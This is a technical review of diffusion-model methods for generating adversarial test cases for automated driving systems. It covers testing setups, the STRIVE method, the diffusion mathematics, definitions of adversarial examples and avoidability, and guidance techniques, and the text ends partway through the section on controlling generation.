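# Diffusion models for generating adversarial tests of automated driving: perception attacks, traffic scenarios and how they are controlled

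## Automated driving tests and how diffusion models generate data

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that produces new data, such as a photograph or the path of a car, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The technique became prominent in image generation around 2020. Researchers on automated driving have since used it to make test cases, which are camera images, laser scans and traffic situations in which a driving system may fail. They call a test case adversarial if it is meant to cause a failure, and a generator controllable if its user can choose what kind of case it produces.

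### The system under test

An automated driving system uses sensor readings to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation under all conditions). *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of testing methods, counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, since software at Levels 1 and 2 only assists a human driver. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, so they need no human help within a set area or set of conditions. Waymo's robotaxis provided 250,000 commercial rides a week in 2025, according to *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025).

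Most automated driving systems are modular. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception module, which outputs a list of surrounding objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. A prediction module estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the future path and speed of the ego vehicle, the vehicle that the system under test drives, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of these modules with one learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, also describe mixed designs, including systems that train perception, prediction and planning jointly, and planners in which a learned model ranks candidate paths from a classical algorithm. They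 report that purely learned planners had not yet outperformed rule-based ones.

In a modular system, a tester can give the planner a perfect list of objects to study its decisions alone, or alter the camera image and check only the perception output. An end-to-end model usually does not take such a list as input, so testing its behaviour in traffic requires sensor data that matches the traffic.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

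In an open-loop test, the recorded or generated scene does not react to the ego vehicle. The planner proposes a path, the tester measures how far it lies from the path the human driver took, and the ego vehicle continues along the recording regardless of what the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out its plan, the surrounding vehicles adjust to it, and the planner has to deal with the resulting situation.

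Open-loop tests are easy to run, but Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) argued in *nuPlan* that their distance-based scores are unsuitable for judging long-term planning. A planner that passes an obstacle on the left where the human driver passed on the right scores badly, even if its decision was good. Planners that learn by imitation also make small errors that compound until the vehicle reaches situations unlike anything in its training data. Open-loop tests hide this important weakness because they keep putting the ego vehicle back on the recorded path. The closed-loop score that Karnchanachari and colleagues use is therefore a weighted sum of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and depends little on resemblance to a human driver. The sum is multiplied by further terms that can reduce the score to zero, for instance after a collision for which the ego vehicle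 is at fault.

However, a closed-loop test can mislead if its traffic is unrealistic. If the other vehicles replay a recording, a car behind may drive into an ego vehicle that braked earlier than the human did, and the test registers a false collision. The reactive vehicles of Karnchanachari and colleagues instead follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and the gap and relative speed to the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with learned traffic and retested a range of planners. Rule-based planners lost the advantage that the simple traffic had given them, and learned planners improved. A planner's result therefore depends partly on how the vehicles around it behave, which also matters when a generator produces those vehicles.

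### Rare events, and the data that testers work with

The most direct evidence of safety would come from driving on public roads and counting crashes, but showing that crashes are rare requires a great deal of driving. A system that crashes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre has a probability of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of covering $n$ kilometres without a crash. A developer therefore needs about $3/\lambda$ crash-free kilometres to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$. For a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres (a round number for illustration), that is 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and every substantial software change arguably restarts the count.

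Kalra and Paddock made this case against pure road testing in 2016. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits them with prompting the move to scenario-based testing, in which engineers select particular traffic situations and run the system through them, mostly in simulation. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded driving, a problem researchers call the "curse of rarity". *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) notes that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because better driving produces fewer near-collisions to learn from.

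Two datasets and one simulator recur throughout the field. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 1,000 annotated 20-second scenes, recorded by a car with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. The nuPlan dataset holds 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, 128 of them with sensor data. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source urban simulator with adjustable weather and sensors, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes as a standard research platform.

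nuScenes, nuPlan and CARLA each have gaps that a generator can inherit. nuScenes contains about five and a half hours of driving, with no collisions. nuPlan excludes night driving and heavy rain because both would have degraded its automatic labels. CARLA can simulate night and rain, but Karnchanachari and colleagues argue that it lacks the realism of real-world maps and real road users' behaviour.

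### Test generators before diffusion

The oldest way to create a dangerous scenario is to write it by hand, for example by having a vehicle in the next lane cut in. This is practical for a few dozen cases but too laborious for the large sets that training or thorough evaluation requires. Automated methods gave one or a few vehicles an objective, typically a collision with the ego vehicle, and searched for motions that met it. Some used reinforcement learning, in which the adversarial vehicle learns by trial and error from a reward. Others used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical estimate of the outcome. According to Rempe and colleagues, most of these studies demonstrated only one or two scenarios. They also had no learned standard of plausible traffic, so little prevented the search from finding collisions that no real driver would cause.

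Learned generators provide such a standard. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to produce data and the other to distinguish it from real data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress data into a short code and decode it again, so decoding new codes produces new data. STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues, builds on a VAE and is the clearest forerunner of the diffusion work.

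STRIVE starts from a traffic model trained on nuScenes. Given a map and two seconds of past motion, the model represents the next six seconds of each vehicle as a code, and decodes all the codes together into trajectories. The method takes a recorded scene, finds its codes, and adjusts them by gradient descent until some vehicle hits the ego vehicle. The term that drives the search is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta^i_t\,\lVert y^i_t-\hat y^{\text{plan}}_t\rVert^2,$$

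where $y^i_t$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$, $\hat y^{\text{plan}}_t$ is the expected position of the ego vehicle, and the weight $\delta^i_t$ is largest for the vehicle and moment already closest to a collision. Nobody has to choose the attacker beforehand. Other terms penalise unlikely codes, large departures from the recorded scene, and collisions among the remaining vehicles. The planner can be a black box (here the word covers prediction and control as well), because the traffic model carries its own approximation of the ego vehicle's path and STRIVE keeps correcting that approximation against the planner's real output. Finally, a second optimisation looks for an ego path that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, the researchers discard the scenario as unsolvable.

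When the ego vehicle used a rule-based planner in closed loop, 27.4% of the optimised scenes ended in a collision, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before optimisation. The second optimisation found a way to avoid 86.8% of these collisions. When the ego vehicle only replayed its recording, and so could not react, 43.7% of the optimised scenes ended in a collision. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, after the researchers had already filtered 1,200 recorded sequences down to fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful collision.

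Compared with a method that directly optimised the accelerations of one preselected vehicle, STRIVE's learned model produced attackers that accelerated half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and more scenarios that were solvable (83.5% against 73.4%). Improving the planner was harder than making it fail. When the team added generated scenarios to the data for tuning the planner's settings, the planner's collision rate on held-out dangerous scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but on ordinary scenes it rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Using a separate group of settings for accident-prone situations brought the collision rate on ordinary scenes back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% on the dangerous ones.

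The VAE traffic model in STRIVE learned from data without collisions, so it assigns a low probability to a vehicle on a collision course. A strong penalty on improbable motion therefore prevents the attack from succeeding. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the ego vehicle. Diffusion models and any other generators that learn from ordinary driving also need some way to handle this conflict between realism and danger.

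Diffusion models promised better samples and easier control over what they generate. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) write in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that GANs are hard to optimise and struggle to capture the full data distribution, which is a problem for testers looking for unusual cases. VAEs train more steadily, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) list low-quality output as their limitation in *Diffusion Models for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. In traffic simulation, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* that hand-made driver models were controllable but unrealistic, while learned ones were realistic but hard to control. Speed was a weaker reason to switch. STRIVE needed six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles, but the way diffusion models work makes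 them slow too.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into data

The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Let $x_0$ be a sample of real data, written as a list of numbers. A fixed forward process, with nothing to learn in it, adds Gaussian noise $T$ times:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}\!\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right).$$

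At step $t$ the process shrinks the sample slightly, by the factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$, and adds independent noise of variance $\beta_t$ to every number. The shrinking keeps the overall spread from growing. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, one can jump to any step directly. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

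Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps and increased $\beta_t$ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Calculating the product shows that the original image retains about 28% of its strength halfway through and about 0.6% at the end, when the result is practically pure noise.

Generation runs the other way. As each forward step is small, a Gaussian is also a good description of the step back, and a neural network with parameters $\theta$ has to supply its mean:

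$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\mathcal{N}\!\left(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right),$$

$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t)=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}-\frac{\beta_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}.$$

The network outputs $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, an estimate of the noise in $x_t$. The formula for the mean in the second line subtracts a suitable fraction of this estimate. Ho and colleagues fixed the variance $\sigma_t^2$ in advance, for instance at $\beta_t$. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) showed that the network can also learn the variance.

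Training needs only examples. One draws a real sample $x_0$, a random step $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, mixes them with the jump formula, and asks the network which noise went in. The loss is the squared error of its answer:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

This is a simplification, since the exact bound on the likelihood of the data weights the steps differently. But the simple, unweighted loss made much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images (lower is better) was 3.17 with the simple loss and 13.51 with the exact bound.

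Sampling starts by drawing $x_T$ from pure Gaussian noise. Each denoising step then computes the mean $\mu_\theta$ and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, except the last step, which produces $x_0$ without added noise. In the original setting, a single image takes a thousand passes through the network, which makes sampling slow. The long chain also makes the process steerable, since a user can give the network an extra input, shift the mean at each step towards an objective, or start from a partly noised draft instead of pure noise.

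### Images, LiDAR scans and trajectories

These formulas apply to any fixed-size array of numbers, not just images. Only the meaning of the array and the network suited to it change between kinds of driving data.

For a camera image, the array has a height, a width and three colour channels, with pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1. A LiDAR scan begins as a cloud of points in space, but a spinning LiDAR fires a vertical stack of beams in one direction after another, so a full turn fits in a grid with a row for each beam and a column for each direction. Each cell of this "range image" holds the measured distance. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the nuScenes sensor has 32 beams, so its range image has 32 rows. The diffusion process adds noise to the distances as it would to brightness values, and after denoising, simple geometry turns each cell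 back into a point. The left and right edges of the grid represent adjacent directions, and cells from which no pulse returned need a special value.

A trajectory generated as a list of positions can describe a car that slides sideways, so Zhong and colleagues add the noise to the driver's actions instead. Their array is a sequence of accelerations and yaw rates (the speed at which the vehicle turns about its vertical axis). A unicycle model, a basic set of equations of motion, computes the resulting positions, speeds and headings. The network also receives a map and the recent motion of the vehicle and its neighbours. It predicts the clean action sequence, whereas Ho and colleagues' network predicts the noise. The two predictions are interchangeable because the jump formula gives one from the other once $x_t$ is known. Each of the 100 denoising steps revises the entire future path at once,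 so the steps do not correspond to moments in the traffic scene. In simulation, a vehicle carries out only the first few actions before the model generates a new path, which it does twice per simulated second.

Much of the realism of a generated trajectory can come from the equations of motion rather than the diffusion model. Zhong and colleagues measured realism by how far the distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) were from those in recorded driving. In their test with a speed-limit rule, this deviation was 0.36 for the full method and above 3.3 for variants without the unicycle model, which supplies the equations of motion. The share of vehicles that collided or left the road was 16% for the full method and over 60% for those variants.

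### Latent diffusion and flow matching

Camera images are large, and running every denoising step on every pixel is expensive. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest pixel-based models of the time at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and the generation of 50,000 images at about five days. Their remedy, latent diffusion, first trains an autoencoder. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image $x$ into a smaller array $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ reconstructs the image from it. Compression by a factor of 8 along each side, one of the settings they tried, turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. Diffusion then takes place on this code, with the same loss as before:

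$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

The decoder runs once, after the last denoising step, and many diffusion models can share one autoencoder. The autoencoder saves computation by discarding detail that people do not notice, but testers cannot assume that a perception network is also unaffected by its loss.

Some newer generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In the notation of *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026), time runs the other way, so $x_0$ is now noise and $x_1$ is data. A straight line joins them, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the velocity along it is $x_1-x_0$. A network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict this velocity under a squared-error loss. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$.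 Many of these lines cross at any point, so the network learns an average of their directions and the resulting paths are not perfectly straight. They are still straighter than those of a comparable diffusion model, which is why flow matching needs fewer steps, according to *StocBench* (2026). *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that flow matching contains the standard diffusion path as a special case.

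### How far the methods have spread

Generative models are now common in research on driving tests, and diffusion models are one of several families in use. Song and colleagues searched the literature in April 2025 and found 91 relevant studies, covering large language models and vision-language models as well as diffusion. Gao and colleagues reviewed papers up to May 2025 and treat diffusion models as one of five types of foundation model for generating and analysing scenarios. Zhou and colleagues searched up to October 2025 but kept only 31 primary studies, partly because they excluded work on attacks, which makes up much of the use of diffusion in perception testing.

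All these figures are counts of papers, and they are little help in judging what manufacturers rely on. Song and colleagues call the use of generative models in driving tests an early-stage practice and list 27 limitations. Zhou and colleagues found that all the earlier reviews they examined named the same major challenge of validating generated scenarios when the field has no standard measure of their quality or relevance.

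## What makes a generated test case adversarial

Driving research took the term "adversarial" from image classification, where it described images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers now also apply it to stickers on road signs, images generated from scratch and the paths of simulated cars. These tests differ in what the generator changes and in what counts as a failure, so success with one kind is weak evidence of success with another.

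### From altered pixels to dangerous traffic

The narrowest meaning is a small adversarial perturbation. Let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to image $x$, and $o(x)$ the correct label, which in practice means the label a person would give. In the definition used by *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ with perturbation $\delta$ if

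$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\delta,\qquad o(x')=o(x),\qquad f(x)=o(x)\neq f(x').$$

The change to the image is small, a person sees the same thing in both versions, and the classifier gets only the original right. The size of the change is measured in pixel values, which are a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks subtle but is usually a large change under any of the standard norms.

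*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can recognise and the classifier gets wrong, so that $o(x)\neq f(x)$, where $o$ gives the human label and $f$ the classifier's. The image need not be an altered version of an existing one, so small perturbations are a special case. One example is a newly manufactured stop sign with an unusual font or size, which people still read as a stop sign. Song and colleagues also used a GAN to generate handwritten digits that a classifier misread, and people confirmed 88.8% of them as the intended digit. That classifier had a mathematical guarantee that perturbations of up to a tenth of the brightness range would succeed at most 5.8% of the time. The guarantee still held, because it covered only those perturbations and not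 newly generated images.

Papers define "unrestricted" adversarial examples differently. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) requires an unambiguous input on which the model makes a confident mistake. *SCOOTER* (2025) criticizes the literature as imprecise and proposes a stricter definition, which brings back a reference image and requires that the change be imperceptible. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) instead requires that the image be drawn from the natural distribution of its class. This definition comes close to that of a natural adversarial example, an ordinary unedited photograph that a classifier gets wrong. Success rates for "unrestricted" attacks in two papers can therefore measure quite different things.

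An adversarial physical object, such as a sign with a printed patch, is made so that a perception network misreads camera images of it. It has to keep causing errors as the car approaches and the light changes, whereas an adversarial digital image only has to cause an error once.

An adversarial vehicle can make an automated driving system fail even when its perception is perfect. *Safe-Sim*, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, describes such a vehicle as a simulated one meant to collide with the ego vehicle, surrounded by others that drive normally and react to what happens. The same learned model moves both the adversarial and the normal vehicles, and a weight in its objective determines which ones seek a collision.

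A safety-critical scenario is one with a collision or a high risk of one, whatever the cause. A child running into the road creates one without any adversary, and an adversarial vehicle may fail to create one if the planner avoids it easily. Some researchers also use a weaker category, the conflict, which is a hazardous situation short of a crash. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first search for conflicts and then alter them until a crash occurs. On Apollo, Baidu's driving software, this method found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods.

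A case that seldom occurs is merely rare if the system handles it. A horse-drawn carriage on a motorway slip road may be absent from a dataset, but if the car slows down and passes it safely, the test has not revealed a failure.

### Attackers and testers

Gilmer and colleagues follow a definition in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. This definition depends on where the input came from, so the image itself need not be special. The important questions for an attacker are what they know about the system, what they can change, and who might notice. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) accordingly requires a valid attack to work against the network and be stealthy to humans.

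How much stealth an attacker needs depends on the situation. Gilmer and colleagues rank attacks from undetectable changes, through inputs that merely look unsuspicious, to unrestricted inputs. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. They criticize the popular stop-sign scenario because someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

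A tester does not assume that anyone intends to cause harm. Under SOTIF, an industry safety standard, testing aims to cover all relevant scenarios, especially hazardous ones, according to a survey by Song and colleagues. When a tester's generator steers a car into the ego vehicle, the collision objective is only a way to search for such scenarios. On a real road, a driver looking at a phone could produce the same motion.

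A tester can ignore stealth but needs test cases to be plausible, and these two properties can conflict. A pixel pattern tuned to one network is hard to notice but would almost never arise by chance, whereas a sign blown over by the wind is easy to notice and does occur. An attacker also needs only one failure that can be triggered reliably, while a tester needs to find different failures, because repeats of the same one teach little.

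### Two formal aims

Research on generated driving failures mostly pursues one of two mathematical aims. Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene*, a diffusion-based scenario generator, state the first as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\tau}\ R_{\text{adv}}(\tau,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau)<c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the set of trajectories of the surrounding vehicles that the generator controls, $\pi$ is the driving system, $R_{\text{adv}}$ measures the risk to the ego vehicle, $C$ measures the loss of naturalness, and $c$ is the limit on that loss. The generator searches for the most dangerous thing the surrounding vehicles could do without behaving too strangely. In practice the limit is approximate. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving supplies natural trajectories, and the number of optimisation steps determines how far the search can move from them.

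Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, pursue the second aim, which is to sample from the failure distribution:

$$p^\star(x)\ \propto\ \mathbb{1}\!\left[\rho(x)\le r_{\text{fail}}\right]p(x).$$

Now $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, for example errors in the sensor readings, and $p(x)$ is how likely that sequence is in normal operation. The robustness $\rho(x)$ is a safety margin, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles in a simulation with those disturbances. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the margin falls to the failure threshold $r_{\text{fail}}$ or below, and 0 otherwise. The formula removes every sequence that does not cause a failure and leaves the relative likelihoods of the rest unchanged.

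A toy problem from the same paper shows how much the two aims can differ. Two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, each come from a standard Gaussian, and the system fails if $|x_0|\ge3$ and $x_1\ge3$, which happens about four times in a million draws. The failures form two separate regions, with corners at $(-3,3)$ and $(3,3)$. The failure distribution gives each region half its weight, concentrated near the corner, where failures are most likely.

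For the same problem, the first aim means maximising the risk $\min(|x_0|,x_1)$ while keeping the naturalness cost $x_0^2+x_1^2$ within a budget $c$. With a budget below 18, the search finds no failure. With a budget of 50, it moves out to about $(5,5)$ or $(-5,5)$, where the probability density is roughly nine million times lower than at the corners. The result depends heavily on $c$, which the problem does not determine. A single search also returns only one of the two regions. Delecki and colleagues name this as the main weakness of optimisation, which tends to settle on one failure, such as the most extreme.

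*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) searches for the most likely failure of a car with noisy sensors as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. Such searches take probability into account, but according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), they still tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

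A weakness of the failure distribution is that someone has to supply $p(x)$. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, sampled sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at an intersection. They assumed Gaussian noise and chose its size to get a reasonable failure rate. Even so, plain random simulation produced between 1.5 and 760 collisions per million runs, depending on where the other vehicle came from. The failures they generated are natural under that assumed noise, but real sensors may not err in the same way.

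The first aim seems to suit a stress test better, since a tester may want to know how the system copes with conditions harsher than the average failure. To describe typical failures, the tester needs the second aim.

### Hard cases

Sato and colleagues used text-to-image diffusion models to generate images such as a blue rectangular sign that a detector labels a stop sign. The perturbation definition does not apply to these images because there is no original image. The unrestricted definition does, as long as people agree that the object is not a stop sign. Most participants agreed, with 11% seeing a stop sign in the images with altered colour and 19% in those with altered shape. But only 65% saw one in photographs of real stop signs, which makes human judgement a somewhat unreliable standard here. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) raises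 a related conceptual problem with defining "wrong" as "different from what people answer", because people could then by definition never be fooled. The blue sign is adversarial for the detector, but it becomes a driving failure only if the car brakes for it where braking is wrong. Similar objects occur on real streets, such as road signs printed on T-shirts.

A collision that no driver could avoid meets any collision-based criterion, yet there is nothing for an engineer to repair. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) therefore treats "avoidable" as an additional property: a proper reaction by the ego vehicle would have prevented the critical situation. Turning this into a test is harder than it sounds. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, who use language models to write collision scenarios, look at the last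 two seconds before impact. They call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+1.5\ \text{m},\qquad a=6.5\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

where $v$ is its speed. At 50 km/h this comes to about 16 metres.

The test readily counts collisions as avoidable. It allows no reaction time and requires only one moment when the car could have avoided the collision, so a collision with a car that cuts in half a second before impact can count as avoidable because the road was clear a second earlier. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic and the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. In their experiments, 40% of collisions counted as avoidable with one speed policy for the ego vehicle and 80% with another. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic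 Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead checks whether both the camera and the LiDAR detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or about 2.7 of the final 3 seconds. A collision can pass this test and fail the one based on space if the danger was visible but the car had no room to avoid it. Both tests also consider only the last few seconds before impact. A crash that is unavoidable two seconds beforehand may have been easy to prevent five seconds beforehand by slowing down near a blind corner.

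A crash caused entirely by the other vehicle can still reveal a weakness in the automated car if the automated car could have avoided it. For example, a driver who runs a red light is to blame for the crash, but the automated car may have had time to brake and not done so. The usual formal model of fault is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out. It prescribes a proper response to each dangerous situation, and a road user who fails to respond that way is responsible for the resulting accident. If nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one party to every collision must have broken these rules, but if a view is obstructed, an accident may happen for which nobody is clearly responsible.

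Many generators don't account for fault. DiffScene's safety objective rewards getting close to the ego vehicle and colliding with it, regardless of who caused the collision. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a study that counted every collision as critical and found afterwards that the pedestrian was responsible for some of them. Other researchers build fault into the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds the responsibility rules to the search's reward, which steers it towards crashes that happen after the tested car has behaved improperly. A search restricted in this way is easier to defend to a developer, but it can miss failures of defensive driving, where the car obeyed every rule but didn't prevent a crash it had time to avoid.

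Legal braking that never appears in the data poses a different problem. Suppose a lorry driver stops abruptly on an open road because the load has shifted. If $C$ measures distance from recorded driving, its value is high for this manoeuvre, and a learned $p(x)$ assigns it very little probability. Under either aim, the generator will tend to avoid the manoeuvre although it is possible. Absence from a dataset is poor evidence that something does not happen, particularly when the dataset is as small as nuScenes. Testers can fill such gaps from other sources. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes drawing test scenarios from police accident databases, dash cameras and studies that film ordinary drivers, and adding conflicts from Waymo's own road testing.

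Finally, a detector can make an error that doesn't change the car's motion. Such component errors without a system failure are common. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks that fooled stop-sign detectors about 45% of the time on average, and none of them made a complete driving system run the sign in simulation. The tracking module, which links detections from one frame to the next, had registered the sign before the car needed to brake. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that researchers often only conjecture that attacks causing an arbitrary wrong prediction lead to a system failure.

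The detector error can still cause violations. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the whole system in mind, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. The first attacks had exploited the same weakness in the detector, but at distances where it did not matter.

These cases suggest three conditions for a useful test case. Failure must be defined in advance, for either the component or the whole car. The system must have been able to respond correctly at a time when it had the information to choose that response. And the situation must be one that could arise by accident, if the case is for a tester, or that someone could create deliberately, if it is for an attacker. Who was at fault is best recorded separately, since it affects liability more than what needs repair.

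### Whether such cases reveal real weaknesses

An adversarial test has found a weakness worth repairing if the system really failed, it could have done better, the situation could arise on a road, and the cause of the failure would also do damage in other situations. The test does not measure how often the weakness would matter.

A failure may be caused by the test rather than the driving system. Replayed traffic produces false collisions, and fooling a detector may not change how the car drives. Testing the complete system in closed loop addresses most of these problems, but the simulation adds its own assumptions. For example, Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often detectors recognised real printed signs at each distance, then had the simulator drop detections at random to match those rates. If real misses come in long runs, the tracker would be less able to bridge them than random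 ones, and the finding of no violations might not hold.

A crash can look avoidable in hindsight even when the planner lacked the information to avoid it. STRIVE's optimiser, for example, searches for an escape route after the crash using the future motion of every other vehicle, which was not available to the planner. Any test of avoidability that considers only geometry has this weakness. It helps to check that the sensors had the other vehicle in view, and to judge the car by a rule it could have followed at the time, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, though the tester then depends on that rule being a good account of proper driving.

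The premise about plausibility is probably the weakest of the four. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimisation. This applies to naturalness scores, because a search for dangerous trajectories that score well will find cases where the score is wrong as well as cases where driving is truly dangerous. The best available check is to compare the generated cases with crashes and conflicts that were not used to train the generator. A case that represents an attack doesn't need to be likely in normal traffic, because the attacker would cause it deliberately. The objection to such cases is that an attacker has easier methods, such as knocking over the sign.

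A failure may be isolated and disappear if the other car arrives a moment later, in which case repairing it achieves almost nothing. Testers can check for this by varying the scenario slightly, trying it on other systems, and seeing whether a repair helps on dangerous scenes that they held back. STRIVE's tuned planner improved on such scenes, which suggests a shared cause. Counts of different failures are weaker evidence of a wider problem. Ghazal and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the positions and speeds that each scenario assigns to the other vehicles, so their figure describes the variety of the inputs. A hundred different cut-ins may all end in a crash because the planner brakes late, and testers would have to trace the failures back through the system to discover that they share one fault.

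## Ways to control what a diffusion model generates

Some ways to control a diffusion model need the gradient of a score, which is the direction in which a small change to the sample raises the score fastest. If the score depends on how a driving system responds, computing the exact gradient requires differentiating through that system. Rule-based planners are often not differentiable, and a tester may not have access to the system's code.

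### Conditioning and classifier-free guidance

Conditioning gives the network an additional input $c$, such as a map or a caption, so that its noise estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. During training, $c$ describes each real example, and the network learns to use it because it helps to predict the noise. During generation, the user supplies $c$. The driving system under test is not involved, so it can be a black box. However, the training data must contain examples of whatever the user requests. A model cannot learn the condition "collision" from nuScenes, for example, because that dataset contains no collisions.

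A conditioned model may follow its input only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthen its effect. In training they randomly replace the condition with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. In generation they run the network both ways at each denoising step and combine the estimates:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

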